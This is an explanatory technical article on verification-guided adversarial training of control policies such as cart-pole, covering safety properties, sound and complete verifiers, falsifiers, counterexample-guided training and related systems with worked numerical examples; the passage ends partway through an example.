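# Verification-guided adversarial training of learned policies

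## Policies, verifiers and counterexamples

Verification-guided adversarial training is a method for making a learned policy obey a safety rule in every situation the rule covers. A policy is a learned function that maps what an agent observes to what it does. After ordinary training, a program called a verifier checks the policy against the rule. If the policy can break the rule, the verifier often returns a counterexample, which is a specific case or region where the policy fails. Engineers then train the policy further on the counterexample and run the check again. The method combines machine learning, which is used to create and change the policy, with formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs instead of only testing them.

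### A pole on a cart

A standard exercise in control puts a pole upright on a cart and lets the cart roll along a short track. Four numbers describe the state: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each time step the policy π reads the state and pushes the cart left or right. The push changes the state, and the new state determines the next push. The policy and its environment, taken together in this way, form a closed loop. If T stands for the physics of one time step, the loop is

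sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, π(sₜ)).

A safety property for this loop needs a set of start states S₀, a safe set of states and a number of steps n. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, write it as

for every s₀ in S₀ and every t ≤ n, sₜ lies in the safe set.

In this version of the cart-pole task, the property is that the pole stays up and the cart stays on its allowed stretch of track for 200 steps. The property must hold for every state in its domain, S₀. Because position, velocity and angle are real numbers, S₀ contains infinitely many states, and the property is false if even one of them leads to a fall.

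Some safety properties concern only one decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must never choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, whatever small errors its sensors make. Checking this does not require modelling any physics. But a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run, because small errors compound. On the cart, a push may leave the pole moving slightly faster, and after enough such pushes nothing can stop it from falling. The cart-pole property therefore covers whole runs of the closed loop.

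### How a good average hides failures

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train such a policy, adjusts the policy's parameters to raise its expected return, the total reward averaged over many sampled episodes. On the cart-pole task, the reward closely tracks the safety rule because the policy earns a reward for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, up to 500 steps. Yet König and colleagues could not prove that any of six tree-based policies with near-maximal return was safe for 200 steps. Since a policy may be safe even without a proof, they also searched for actual violations. For one policy, they sampled 10⁸ start states and found 12 that led to a violation.

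Training had left those failures in place because they barely affect the average return. Even if each one lost the full 500 points, the average would fall by only 0.00006, which is far too little for a learning algorithm to detect. If each evaluation ran 1,000 random episodes, only about one evaluation in 8,000 would find such a failure.

If a policy fails with probability ε per episode, the chance that N independent episodes show no failure is (1 − ε)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−εN). That chance is still 37% at N = 1/ε and falls to 5% at about N = 3/ε. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid whose task was to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so an evaluation a third as long as training could easily have missed the fault. They also imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident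 outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would need to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that the car was worth deploying.

Learning from demonstrations has a related weakness, and its failures can be common. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017), a learner inferred the reward from 10,000 demonstrated paths across an 8 × 8 grid, all of which reached the goal and avoided the unsafe cells. The learner located the goal but treated the unsafe cells like any others, and its policy had an 82.6% chance of entering one within 64 steps. Nothing in the demonstrations marked those cells as dangerous, which is the information a counterexample supplies.

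### Verifiers and falsifiers

A falsifier is a program that searches for counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. A crude falsifier simulates the cart from a million random starts, while a more sophisticated one concentrates on the starts from which the pole wobbles most.

A verifier can prove the property for every state in the domain at once. For the cart-pole task, the verifier in VESPA represents sets of states as boxes, which give a range of values for each of the four state variables. It starts with a box covering the whole start region, splits it wherever the policy switches push direction, computes for each piece a new box that is certain to contain every state one step later, and repeats. If no box leaves the safe set in 200 rounds, no start state can lead to a failure.

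A verifier is sound if the policy has the property whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if it proves the property whenever the property holds and returns a real counterexample whenever the property fails. The box method is sound but not complete. Its boxes over-approximate the reachable states, meaning that they contain every state the cart can reach and possibly some that it cannot, so a box may extend outside the safe set even though no real run does. The failure reported in that case is called a spurious counterexample. Spurious counterexamples waste some computation during training, but a false proof would be much worse because it would lead to accepting a policy that lacks the property.

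Papers differ in what they call a verifier. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) calls a search tool sound if the failures it reports are real, and complete if it always finds a failure when one exists. It calls a tool with both properties a verifier and a tool that is only sound a falsifier. The survey by Marzari and colleagues also counts over-approximating methods as formal verification. This wider usage is more convenient for policies, because complete tools are often too slow for them. The stricter kind of tool is then called a "complete verifier".

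Any proof applies to a model of the environment. König and colleagues need to know the cart's equations, and their guarantee covers only the stated number of steps.

### Infinitely many constraints, then a finite list

Boetius and colleagues state the goal as an optimisation problem. Let θ be the policy's parameters and J(θ) the task loss, for instance the negative of the expected return. Let f(θ, x) be a number that is negative exactly when the policy with parameters θ violates the property in case x. The problem is then to

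minimise J(θ) subject to f(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in the domain.

For the cart, x is a start state, and f can measure how much room the run leaves. Write φₜ for the pole's angle at step t and pₜ for the cart's position, with limits φₘₐₓ and pₘₐₓ. One suitable choice is

f(θ, x) = the smallest value, over all steps t ≤ 200, of 1 − |φₜ|/φₘₐₓ and 1 − |pₜ|/pₘₐₓ.

If the pole never leans more than half its permitted angle and the cart uses 90% of its track, f is 0.1. If the cart overshoots the limit by 5%, f is −0.05.

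Safety is a constraint here because good performance elsewhere cannot compensate for violating a constraint. Adding a penalty for falling to the loss would be easier, but if the penalty is averaged over episodes, a sufficiently rare failure barely changes the loss, which is the problem described in the previous section. The difficulty with the constraint is that it must hold for every start state. This gives infinitely many constraints, and no training algorithm can go through them one by one.

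The loop replaces them with a finite list that grows:

1. Train the policy on J(θ) alone, with the list empty.
2. Run the verifier on the policy. If it proves f(θ, x) ≥ 0 over the whole domain, stop.
3. Otherwise add the counterexample x to the list, train again so that f(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0 for every xᵢ on the list, and go back to step 2.

The finite problem in step 3 is a relaxation of the full one. It drops almost all of the constraints, so its lowest achievable loss is equal to or lower than that of the full problem. If training solves the finite problem exactly and the verifier then finds no violations, the policy satisfies all the constraints, including those never put on the list, and no safe policy can have a lower loss. A short list of constraints can therefore be enough to solve the full problem, which has infinitely many, provided that the list contains the cases that matter.

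For neural networks, only the safety part of that argument holds. Training finds a local minimum at best, so the policy is not guaranteed to have the lowest loss. Any policy the loop returns is still safe, however it was trained, because a sound verifier found no counterexamples in its last run. Nothing so far guarantees that the loop ends, since an infinite domain can keep supplying new counterexamples.

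Practical versions often relax the formula. VESPA, for example, imposes no hard constraints during training. It traces each failing region back several steps, to states where the policy might still have kept the pole from falling, and starts half of the new training episodes there. The other half begin from the usual start states, so that the policy stays able to do the ordinary task. Only running the verifier again can show whether this training fixed the failures.

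### The difference from ordinary adversarial training

Adversarial training as most machine-learning researchers know it also trains a model on its own failures. In its usual form it minimises

the average, over training examples (x, y), of the largest loss L(θ, x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here y is the correct answer for x, and δ is a small change to the input, such as a faint pattern laid over an image. An attack searches for the δ that raises the loss most. A common attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and brings it back to within ε of x whenever a step takes it too far.

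Boetius and colleagues class such attacks as falsifiers. Gradient descent is a local search, so it can settle on a mildly harmful δ and miss a much worse one nearby. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that the model is safe. The search also stays within a distance ε of the training examples, whereas a safety property covers a domain specified in advance, including parts that may have no training data. Because the formula averages the loss over examples, the model can do badly on a few of them and still reach a low loss.

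Verification-guided training overlaps with adversarial training. When the domain is a small neighbourhood of one state and the property forbids certain actions there, Marzari and colleagues note that proving safety may amount to certifying adversarial robustness at that state. Boetius and colleagues count early adversarial training as one instance of the same alternation between finding violations and removing them. Verification adds a meaningful stopping point, which is a proof that the policy satisfies the property. Adversarial training alone ends when the budget runs out or the attacks stop succeeding, and they may stop succeeding only because they are too weak.

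Falsifiers can still be very effective. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of an agent to predict which starting conditions would make the final agent fail. On the humanoid, this reduced the median number of episodes needed to find a failure from 110,000 with random testing to 33. They note that such an efficient search could supply failures for adversarial training. Unlike a verifier's proof, however, the search assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures, so it could miss a wholly new kind of failure.

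### From programs to policies

The loop predates its use on neural networks. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes a method for verifying programs using simpler abstract models. An abstract model may admit spurious counterexamples, and the method analyses each one to refine the model, leaving the program unchanged.

Program synthesis uses counterexamples to change the program itself. In *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006), Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues let a programmer write a partial program with holes in it and a specification of what the finished program should compute. One solver filled the holes so that the program was correct on a short list of inputs. A second solver looked for an input on which the program was still wrong and, if it found one, added it to the list. This is the three-step loop above,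 with the hole contents in place of θ. The loop must end because a program that reads m bits has only 2ᵐ possible inputs, and in practice a few rounds were enough. The system completed the hardest part of an implementation of the AES cipher in about an hour. Two years later, in *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík extended the algorithm to concurrent programs under the name counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS.

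Neural networks followed in 2010, when Pulina and Tacchella verified and repaired a network with three hidden neurons in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. The network predicted one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from six joint angles, and its output was supposed to stay within ±0.35 metres. At first they could prove only a range of ±0.575 metres. They suspected that the network might be weak where the over-approximation was weak, so they added spurious counterexamples to the training data, and the proved range shrank to ±0.450 metres.

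Pulina and Tacchella tested the hunch more directly in a second experiment. They added one spurious counterexample to the training data, labelled with the true answer from a simulator of the arm, and could then prove a range of ±0.4. For ten control networks, each trained with one random extra point instead, the range was between ±0.47 and ±0.6. Adding a second spurious counterexample brought the range to ±0.355, almost the target. The experiment used one tiny network with ten controls per round, and they had no theory of why the counterexamples helped. They also found that retraining on an added point could destroy a guarantee they had already proved, so the loop has to check the whole property again after every round.

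Their network made predictions but did not control anything. Zhou and Li applied the approach to policies, using a checker that computes the probability of reaching unsafe states and a learner that avoids the counterexamples. On the grid described above, with the permitted risk set at 5%, their method produced a policy with a 4.2% chance of entering an unsafe cell. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) applied CEGIS to control tasks such as an inverted pendulum, but left the neural policy unchanged. Its loop synthesised a simple program that imitates the policy and corrected that program until a proof succeeded. The program then overrode the network whenever the network's action would take the system outside the proven region.

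Trainify, a 2022 system by Jin and colleagues that König and colleagues discuss, combines the two lines of work. It divides the state space into finitely many abstract states and trains and verifies a neural policy on them. Where the property fails, it divides those states more finely, as in abstraction refinement, then trains a new policy from scratch. VESPA instead fine-tunes the existing policy.

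## Stating the safety property and choosing a verifier

A verifier can only check a property that someone has stated exactly, and the form of the property determines how much of the environment the engineers must model. A property can restrict single decisions, the next K steps, or the whole future of the closed loop.

### A rule about single decisions

A rule of this kind consists of a set X of inputs and a condition that the policy's output must meet for every input in X. The robot that must not drive into an obstacle, an example from Marzari and colleagues, reads laser distances and the position of its goal. Its network computes a score y for each of three actions (forward, left and right), and the robot takes the action with the highest score. Let X contain the reading for an obstacle directly ahead, together with every reading that differs from it by at most ε in each number. The rule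 is then

max(y_left, y_right) > y_forward for every x in X.

Most network verifiers read such rules in a standard file format called VNN-LIB. The file describes a violation of the rule, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on a yearly contest between verifiers. A verifier proves the rule by showing that no input fits this description. If an engineer mistakenly writes the rule itself into the file, the verifier will return safe inputs as counterexamples.

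A verifier needs only the network to check the rule, but the person writing the rule needs knowledge of the environment to decide which actions are dangerous in which states. That decision is easy for a robot facing a wall but much harder for a cart with a swinging pole, where the right push depends on what happens afterwards.

### Safety for K steps, and safety forever

The cart-pole property from the previous section covers K = 200 steps. To check it, the verifier needs the physics T in a form for which it can compute bounds. T need not be exact, provided that the set of next states it predicts always contains the true one. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, accept any dynamics built from a list of supported operations, which includes arithmetic, trigonometric functions and the usual neural-network layers. A network that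 has learned to predict the next state can therefore stand in for the equations, although the proof is then about that network. Disturbances such as gusts of wind enter as an extra input w that may take any value in a stated range:

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, π(sₜ), wₜ).

A K-step property can also require the policy to succeed within K steps. König and colleagues verify a policy for a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The property is that, from every start state, the car reaches the hilltop within 200 steps. Both kinds of property become harder to verify as K grows, because the verifier has to follow the whole start region through every step and its approximation errors build up.

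A proof for 200 steps leaves step 201 open. Safety forever requires a set C that contains all the start states, lies inside the safe set and is forward invariant, which means that

T(s, π(s)) is in C for every s in C.

Every step from a state in C ends in C, so a system that starts in C stays there forever. The verifier therefore has to check only a single step, but it must check that step from every state in C. The model must also be right everywhere in C, including states that the policy never visits from its usual starts. Engineers also have to find C, and the safe set itself rarely works. For example, a cart at the edge of its track and rolling outwards is still safe, but it will be unsafe one step later. C usually comes from a certificate, a function that engineers train together with the policy.

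### A failure that cannot happen

A system with one state variable is enough to show how a verifier can raise a false alarm. Let the next state be x′ = x + u, let the policy be u = −0.8x, and let x start in [−1, 1]. Safety requires |x′| ≤ 1.5. Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives x′ = 0.2x, so the exact set of next states is [−0.2, 0.2], which satisfies the property by a wide margin.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to compute bounds, replaces each quantity with its range and combines the ranges. Here x lies in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.8, 0.8], so their sum x′ lies in [−1.8, 1.8]. This over-approximation extends past 1.5, so a verifier that treats any overlap with the unsafe states as a failure will report one. Interval arithmetic does not track which u the policy outputs for each x, so it includes x′ = 1.8, which would require x = 1 and u = 0.8, even though the policy outputs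 0.8 only when x = −1.

Splitting the domain at 0 restores some of that information:

- For x in [−1, 0], u lies in [0, 0.8], so x′ lies in [−1, 0.8].
- For x in [0, 1], u lies in [−0.8, 0], so x′ lies in [−0.8, 1].

Both ranges stay within ±1.5, so the property holds on each half and therefore on the whole domain. Branch and bound does this systematically. It computes bounds, sets aside every piece on which they prove the property, then splits the remaining pieces and repeats.

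How many splits it takes depends on how much room the property leaves. For a piece that runs from a to a + h, interval arithmetic gives

[0.2a − 0.8h, 0.2a + h],

which overshoots the exact image by 0.8h at each end. Halving the pieces halves the error. If safety required |x′| ≤ 0.25, equal pieces could be no wider than 0.0625, and the verifier would need 32 of them. With a limit of exactly 0.2, the property would still be true but no finite number of splits could prove it. With a limit of 0.1 it would be false, and trying x = 1 would show this at once. Cutting each of the cart's four state variables into 32 parts would already give over a million pieces, so practical verifiers split only where their bounds are too loose, and they give up when their time runs out.

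Without splitting, the errors multiply over several steps, because interval arithmetic widens the range by a factor of 1.8 at each step while the true range shrinks to a fifth. After five steps the computed range is about ±18.9 and the true one ±0.00032. Splitting at 0 stops this growth, because the two images together make up [−1, 1], the domain the system started from. The split check therefore also proves that [−1, 1] is forward invariant, so the system is safe forever.

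### Five families of verifier

| Family | Guarantee | Main cost | What it returns on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical constraint solving | Complete for networks of linear layers and ReLUs | Combinations of neuron states | One exact input |
| Mixed-integer programming | Complete for the same networks, with dynamics of the same kind | Combinations of 0/1 variables | One exact input, if wanted the worst one |
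| Bound propagation with branch and bound | Sound; given enough time, settles any property that holds or fails by a margin | Number of pieces | A concrete input, or "unknown" |
| Reachable sets | Sound for K steps, usually not complete | Steps, dimensions and number of sets | A region, possibly spurious |
| Model checking of an abstract model | Sound with no limit on steps, not complete | Number of abstract states | One or more abstract states, possibly spurious |

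A logical constraint solver, or SMT solver, takes the network, the domain and the negation of the property as one set of constraints and looks for values that satisfy all of them. Any such values are a counterexample, and if the solver shows that none exist, the property holds. The search is difficult because of the network's nonlinear units. A common one, the ReLU, outputs its input z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so each ReLU creates two cases, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Tools such as NeuralSAT record why a combination failed and use that to skip others.

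Mixed-integer programming expresses the same two cases in inequalities. If z lies between ℓ < 0 and u > 0, the output y of the ReLU satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·b, y ≤ z − ℓ(1 − b), with b either 0 or 1.

Setting b = 1 forces y = z, and b = 0 forces y = 0. A solver can then find the worst violation by minimising the safety margin, whereas an SMT solver returns the first violation it finds. The cart's equations contain sines and cosines, which do not fit this scheme. The solver dReal accepts them, but it works to a numerical tolerance, so a failure it reports very close to the limit needs checking.

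Bound propagation keeps the link between quantities that interval arithmetic loses. In the example above, the verifier α,β-CROWN would carry u along as −0.8x, arrive at x′ = 0.2x and finish without a single split. Linear steps cause no error in this method. A ReLU whose input may have either sign does, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), with any α from 0 to 1.

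For z between −1 and 1 the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which gives 0.5 at z = 0 where the true value is 0. Let F be the quantity that must stay positive. The verifier starts at F and works back towards the input, replacing each ReLU by the upper or the lower line according to the sign of its weight, until it has one linear function below the whole computation:

F(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in the box.

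A linear function takes its smallest value over a box at a corner that is trivial to find. If that value is positive, the property holds on the box. Li and colleagues say one such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

If the value is not positive, α,β-CROWN splits the box. On a smaller box the lines lie closer to the ReLU, and many ReLU inputs keep the same sign throughout, so those ReLUs cause no error. The verifier can cut the longest side, or the side i with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − ℓᵢ), where uᵢ − ℓᵢ is the length of that side. The second choice favours the input that affects the bound most, and Li and colleagues usually prefer it, though it does not always help. A graphics processor handles tens of thousands of pieces at once. In practice, splitting comes last, after a gradient search for a counterexample and then a single pass of bounds that tries to prove the property outright.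 Only the cases that neither step settles go to branch and bound, which continues the search for counterexamples inside each piece. The same bounds can serve as a training loss.

Verifiers based on reachable sets follow a region through the closed loop one step at a time. The region can be a box or a zonotope, which is the set of all points c + Gξ, where c is the centre, G is a matrix and each entry of ξ ranges over [−1, 1]. In the one-variable example, a zonotope gives x = ξ and u = −0.8ξ, so x′ = 0.2ξ, which is exact. A box bounds x and u separately, so it loses the connection between them. Zonotopes are harder to use with decision-tree policies, which divide the state space by cuts such as "pole angle above 0.02". Cutting a box this way leaves two boxes, but a cut zonotope is in general no longer a zonotope, so the verifier has to enclose each part in a larger one. König and colleagues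 therefore recommend zonotopes when the physics couples the variables strongly and boxes when the tree makes many cuts. They used boxes for the cart and zonotopes for the car in the valley.

VESPA's verifier returns "unsafe" whenever the reachable set extends past the edge of the safe set, even though the failure may be spurious. Dividing the start region and verifying each part separately gives a more informative result. For the car, König and colleagues divided the region into 16,384 strips by position, so they could report what share of the strips was provably safe even when they had no full proof for a policy.

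For rules about single decisions, the evidence on speed favours bound propagation. Li and colleagues say that SMT and mixed-integer methods scale poorly. They belong to the group that develops α,β-CROWN, but the survey by Marzari and colleagues supports their claim. Many tools took similar times on a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, but on reinforcement-learning policies for tasks such as cart-pole and landing a spacecraft, bound propagation became faster than the exact solvers as the number of properties grew. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN came first of 13 tools, with the zonotope-based PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth. It is unclear how far these results apply to long closed-loop runs, because the survey tested robustness to sensor noise at a single decision, and Marzari and colleagues note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks.

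A tool's "safe" verdict may also fall short of a proof. One competition entry, SobolBox, samples the network, estimates the range of its outputs and declares the property proved if the estimate stays within limits. Its developer describes such verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV, which came fifth, mostly computes reachable sets, but its mode for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees. If the training loop relied on either kind of result, we could no longer argue that every policy it returns is safe. Implementations of sound methods can have bugs too. ACT, another entrant, runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that each result falls within the computed bounds. This test takes little compute, and anyone can add it to a verifier.

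### Testing a reported failure

If a verifier returns a single input or start state, the engineer can test it in one run by starting the simulator in that state, letting the policy act, and checking the property at every step. In the one-variable example, the computed range exceeded the limit at both ends, so the natural states to try are the two ends of the domain. The system moves from x = 1 to 0.2 and from x = −1 to −0.2, both well within the limit.

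A region takes more work. VESPA traces the failing part of a box back through earlier steps by undoing the recorded actions one at a time. Simulated runs can then start from points in the earlier region, preferably with some chosen by a search that reduces the safety margin rather than all at random. The tracing is also approximate and may lead to states the policy never reaches. A failure found by starting mid-run counts against the property only if some permitted start state leads to the state where that run started, so the final test has to begin in S₀.

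Any of these runs that violates the property is a real counterexample. If none does, the region may still be unsafe, because failures can be too rare for a few thousand runs to find. The region should then be split and its parts verified again, until the bounds prove them safe or a real failure is found.

Abstract models add another difficulty because an abstract path may not correspond to any real run. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) simulates counterexamples from an abstract model for the agent to learn from. A simulation ends when the agent reaches an unsafe state or when no concrete transition matches the next abstract one. The second outcome can mean that the abstraction classed safe states as unsafe.

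Rounding errors can make it unclear whether a counterexample is real or spurious. A verifier usually reasons about exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with limited precision, so a violation of one part in a million may appear in one and not the other. Ladner and colleagues describe how the competition changed its rules in 2026 to address this. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that met the specification within a tolerance. This widened the problem, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another refuted only the widened version. The organisers now run the network on each submitted input in a fixed software environment. The input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output does too, the counterexample stands, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points, whereas a correct answer earns 10. If the output misses by no more than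 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

A training loop can use this rule with little change. Counterexamples that the deployed software reproduces are real failures. Near misses are still worth training on, because a policy that passes by 10⁻⁵ has no useful margin.

### Trainify and the refinement of an abstract model

Model checking works on systems with finitely many states, but the cart has infinitely many. Dividing the state space into cells and treating each cell as one abstract state makes the number finite, but an ordinary policy may push left in one part of a cell and right in another. Trainify avoids this problem by training the policy on the cells from the start. For a state with n variables, the network takes 2n inputs, the lower and upper limits of the current cell in each variable, so every state in a cell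 leads to the same action.

*Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) had already used such training and model checking on four control tasks, and suggested using counterexamples to guide training as a next step. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) achieves the same uniformity by adding a layer of fixed parameters after the input, so standard training algorithms can run unchanged.

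To verify the policy, Trainify then builds a graph of the cells. For each cell, it evaluates the network once to get the action, computes a box that contains every possible next state, and draws an arrow to each cell that the box touches. In the valley task, suppose the action is 0.001 in the cell with position in [0, 0.2] and velocity in [0, 0.02]. The box of next states has position in [0, 0.22] and velocity in [−0.0035, 0.0165]. A standard model checker then examines the finished graph. The size of the network hardly affects this check, because the checker uses only the graph. The cells that the arrows can reach from the start form a set that the system never leaves, so if all of them are safe, the policy is safe for any number of steps.

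If the property fails, the model checker returns the cells where it fails, and Trainify splits them. Halving a cell along all n variables would produce 2ⁿ new cells, so Trainify halves only the variables that appear in the property. For the property "the car eventually reaches position 0.45", the cell above becomes two cells with positions [0, 0.1] and [0.1, 0.2], with the velocity range unchanged. Trainify does not test whether the counterexample was real. A finer grid can repair a real failure by giving the policy more freedom to choose different actions in neighbouring states, and can remove a spurious one by tightening the boxes. Skipping the test causes some unnecessary rounds of training.

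It is uncertain whether Trainify trains a new policy from scratch after each refinement. The paper uses the word "resume" for training on the refined state space, which suggests that the network keeps its weights. The design allows this, since smaller cells change the values of the network's inputs but not the number of inputs. The paper also uses the word "retrain", so the wording does not settle the matter, but continued training is the more natural reading.

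On six control tasks, Trainify produced policies that passed every property, and simulation found no violations. For policies trained in the usual way, the reachability tool Verisig 2.0 could prove only 8 of 16 cases. This comparison somewhat favours Trainify, because Verisig does not support several of the property types involved, and missing proofs for those types are due to the tool, not the policy. However, simulation did find violations of some of the unproved properties. Safety came with little loss of performance. In ten comparisons of total reward, the policies trained on cells did better in four, equally well in four and worse in two. All six tasks have few state variables, and the developers leave systems with many to future work. Splitting only the relevant variables slows the growth in the number of cells but does not stop it, and *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance* warns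 that repeated refinement can break an abstract state space into too many fragments to analyse.

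## Finding counterexamples, and whether the loop ends

Training can use any real counterexample, whether a falsifier or a verifier found it. Falsifiers are usually faster, so engineers run one first, train the policy on the failures it finds, and repeat until it finds no more. Then they run the verifier, and if it finds a counterexample that the falsifier missed, they train the policy again.

Boetius and colleagues often needed several more rounds with the verifier after their falsifier had stopped finding failures, though ideally the verifier would run only once, at the end. They repaired 50 cases of a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and 34 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. On the digits, a gradient-based falsifier took about a tenth of the verifier's time and sometimes found larger violations. Starting with this falsifier was fastest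 in 70% of the cases, while using the verifier alone was fastest in 26%.

The same falsifier generally found nothing on the aircraft networks, although all 34 violated their property. A second falsifier, SpecAttack, which searches the domain globally, found failures there about ten times faster than the verifier. But its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The aircraft networks have five inputs, and SpecAttack gave no advantage on the digit network, which has 784. A failed search by one falsifier is therefore weak evidence of safety, and another kind is worth trying before starting a long verifier run.

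### Projected gradient descent

The gradient-based falsifier uses projected gradient descent, the attack common in adversarial training. Here it keeps θ fixed and changes x until the safety margin f(θ, x) is negative:

1. Pick a random x in the domain.
2. Compute f(θ, x) and its gradient with respect to x.
3. Move x a small distance η in the direction that lowers f, for instance by x ← x − η·sign(∇ₓf).
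4. If a coordinate of x has left the domain, set it to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. If f(θ, x) < 0, return x. Otherwise go back to step 2, and after a set number of steps start again from a new random point.

Suppose x is a single number in [−1, 1] and the current policy has the margin

f(x) = the smaller of |x + 0.5| + 0.1 and 2|x − 0.8| − 0.05.

The property fails only for x between 0.775 and 0.825, which is 2.5% of the domain. A search from x = 0.5 with η = 0.1 finds a failure in three steps, as the margin falls from 0.55 to 0.35, 0.15 and then −0.05. A search from x = 0 moves left and settles at −0.5, where the margin is 0.1 and every small step raises it. A search from x = 0.55 reaches 0.75, steps over the failing interval to 0.85, and alternates between those two points until η shrinks.

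If η does shrink, about 34% of starting points lead to the failure. Boetius and colleagues used ten random restarts, which would miss the failure only 1.5% of the time here, while ten random samples without descent would miss it 78% of the time. But restarts only help if at least one starts where descent leads to a failure. If that region covered a millionth of the domain, ten restarts would almost certainly miss it.

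The method in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) keeps every violating point along the search path, so one search can supply several training cases. It also offers two other falsifiers: a network that learns to turn random numbers into counterexamples, and a particle swarm, in which many candidate points move towards the best ones found so far.

### Searching over whole runs

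For the cart-pole property, x is a start state and f is the smallest margin over 200 steps, so the gradient has to pass through the whole closed loop. By the chain rule, the effect of the start state on sₜ is the product

Dₜ₋₁ ⋯ D₁D₀,

where Dₖ is the derivative of one closed-loop step at sₖ. If every step shrinks differences to a fifth, as in the one-variable system of the previous section, the product after 200 steps is about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ and the gradient from the late steps vanishes. If every step enlarges differences by 10%, the product is about 190 million, and a tiny move of the start state produces a completely different run. A policy that can only push left or right adds another problem, because a small change of state usually leaves the push the same, so the derivative carries no information about when the policy should switch.

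Falsifiers for long runs therefore often use only the value of f. They may sample starts at random, move a swarm of candidate starts, or use Bayesian search, which fits a statistical model to the runs so far and tries the starts that look most likely to lead to failure.

A verifier that cannot complete a proof can still narrow the search. In *RampoNN* (2025), reachability analysis discards groups of runs that are provably safe, and a falsifier searches the rest. How much this narrows the search depends on how tight the bounds are. For a model of an engine controller, a network type designed for tight analysis gave a reachable set only 19% larger than the true one. The standard analysis of a ReLU network gave one more than 1,000 times too large, which left nearly every group for the falsifier to search.

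### Model checking followed by a risk-guided search

In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) work from logged runs of the policy, without the environment's equations. They group similar states into clusters, connect two clusters when a logged run moved from one to the other, and estimate each transition's probability from the log. A separate network, the risk critic, predicts the future safety cost from each state, and clusters with a high predicted cost count as unsafe. Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, then checks a property such as "with probability at least 0.95, the agent reaches its goal without entering an unsafe cluster".

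If Storm finds no violation, a search begins from the logged states with the highest predicted risk. At each step, five networks trained on the logged data encode the current state and action. If their encodings agree closely, the log probably covers that state and action well. The search then shifts the state to increase the error of the policy's value function, since a large error suggests that the state is unfamiliar. It records a violation when the risk critic's prediction exceeds a threshold.

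Within 100 episodes, the new search found 94 violations in a maze and 86 in a second navigation task, while Storm found 5 to 11 per task. On a third task, insulin dosing for a simulated patient, an older method, DRLFuzz, found more violations, but they were much closer to the logged data. DRLFuzz was also the fastest method and found more varied failures in both navigation tasks. The new search's clearest advantage is therefore in finding unfamiliar failures on the dosing task, where harm builds up over many decisions.

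The results also show that a clean report from Storm is weak evidence of safety in this setting. Le and colleagues added a shield that hands control to a safer policy when the predicted risk is high. Storm then found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still recorded 63 and 57 violations. A graph built from logged runs can omit transitions that the policy makes, so it is not an over-approximation. Its clusters also represent the policy imperfectly. About 83% of them preserved the policy's own action on one navigation task, but only 37% did on the dosing task.

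Le and colleagues state a theorem that the two stages together miss a violation with probability at most δ. It assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a cluster already flagged as risky, that the critic is accurate everywhere, and that the five networks fail to detect unfamiliar situations with probability at most δ. Establishing all of this would require already knowing most of what the safety check is meant to find out. The search also starts from a limited number of logged states, so it may never reach an unfamiliar region that the networks would have detected.

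Its recorded violations also need the simulator test described in the previous section, because each is a prediction by the critic, sometimes at a state the search has altered.

### The worst counterexample or the first one

Boetius and colleagues call a verifier "early-exit" if it stops at the first violation and "optimal" if it finds the worst violation, the x with the lowest f(θ, x). With branch and bound, an early-exit verifier can stop as soon as it finds a violation in any piece of the domain, while an optimal verifier has to continue until no remaining piece could contain a worse violation than those already found.

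A problem with one parameter shows what the extra work can achieve. Let the property be θ − x ≥ 0 for every x in [0, 1], and let training keep |θ| as small as possible. The solution is θ = 1. The loop starts at θ = 0, where every x above 0 is a counterexample.

An optimal verifier returns x = 1, where the violation is largest. Training then sets θ = 1, and the next check proves the property.

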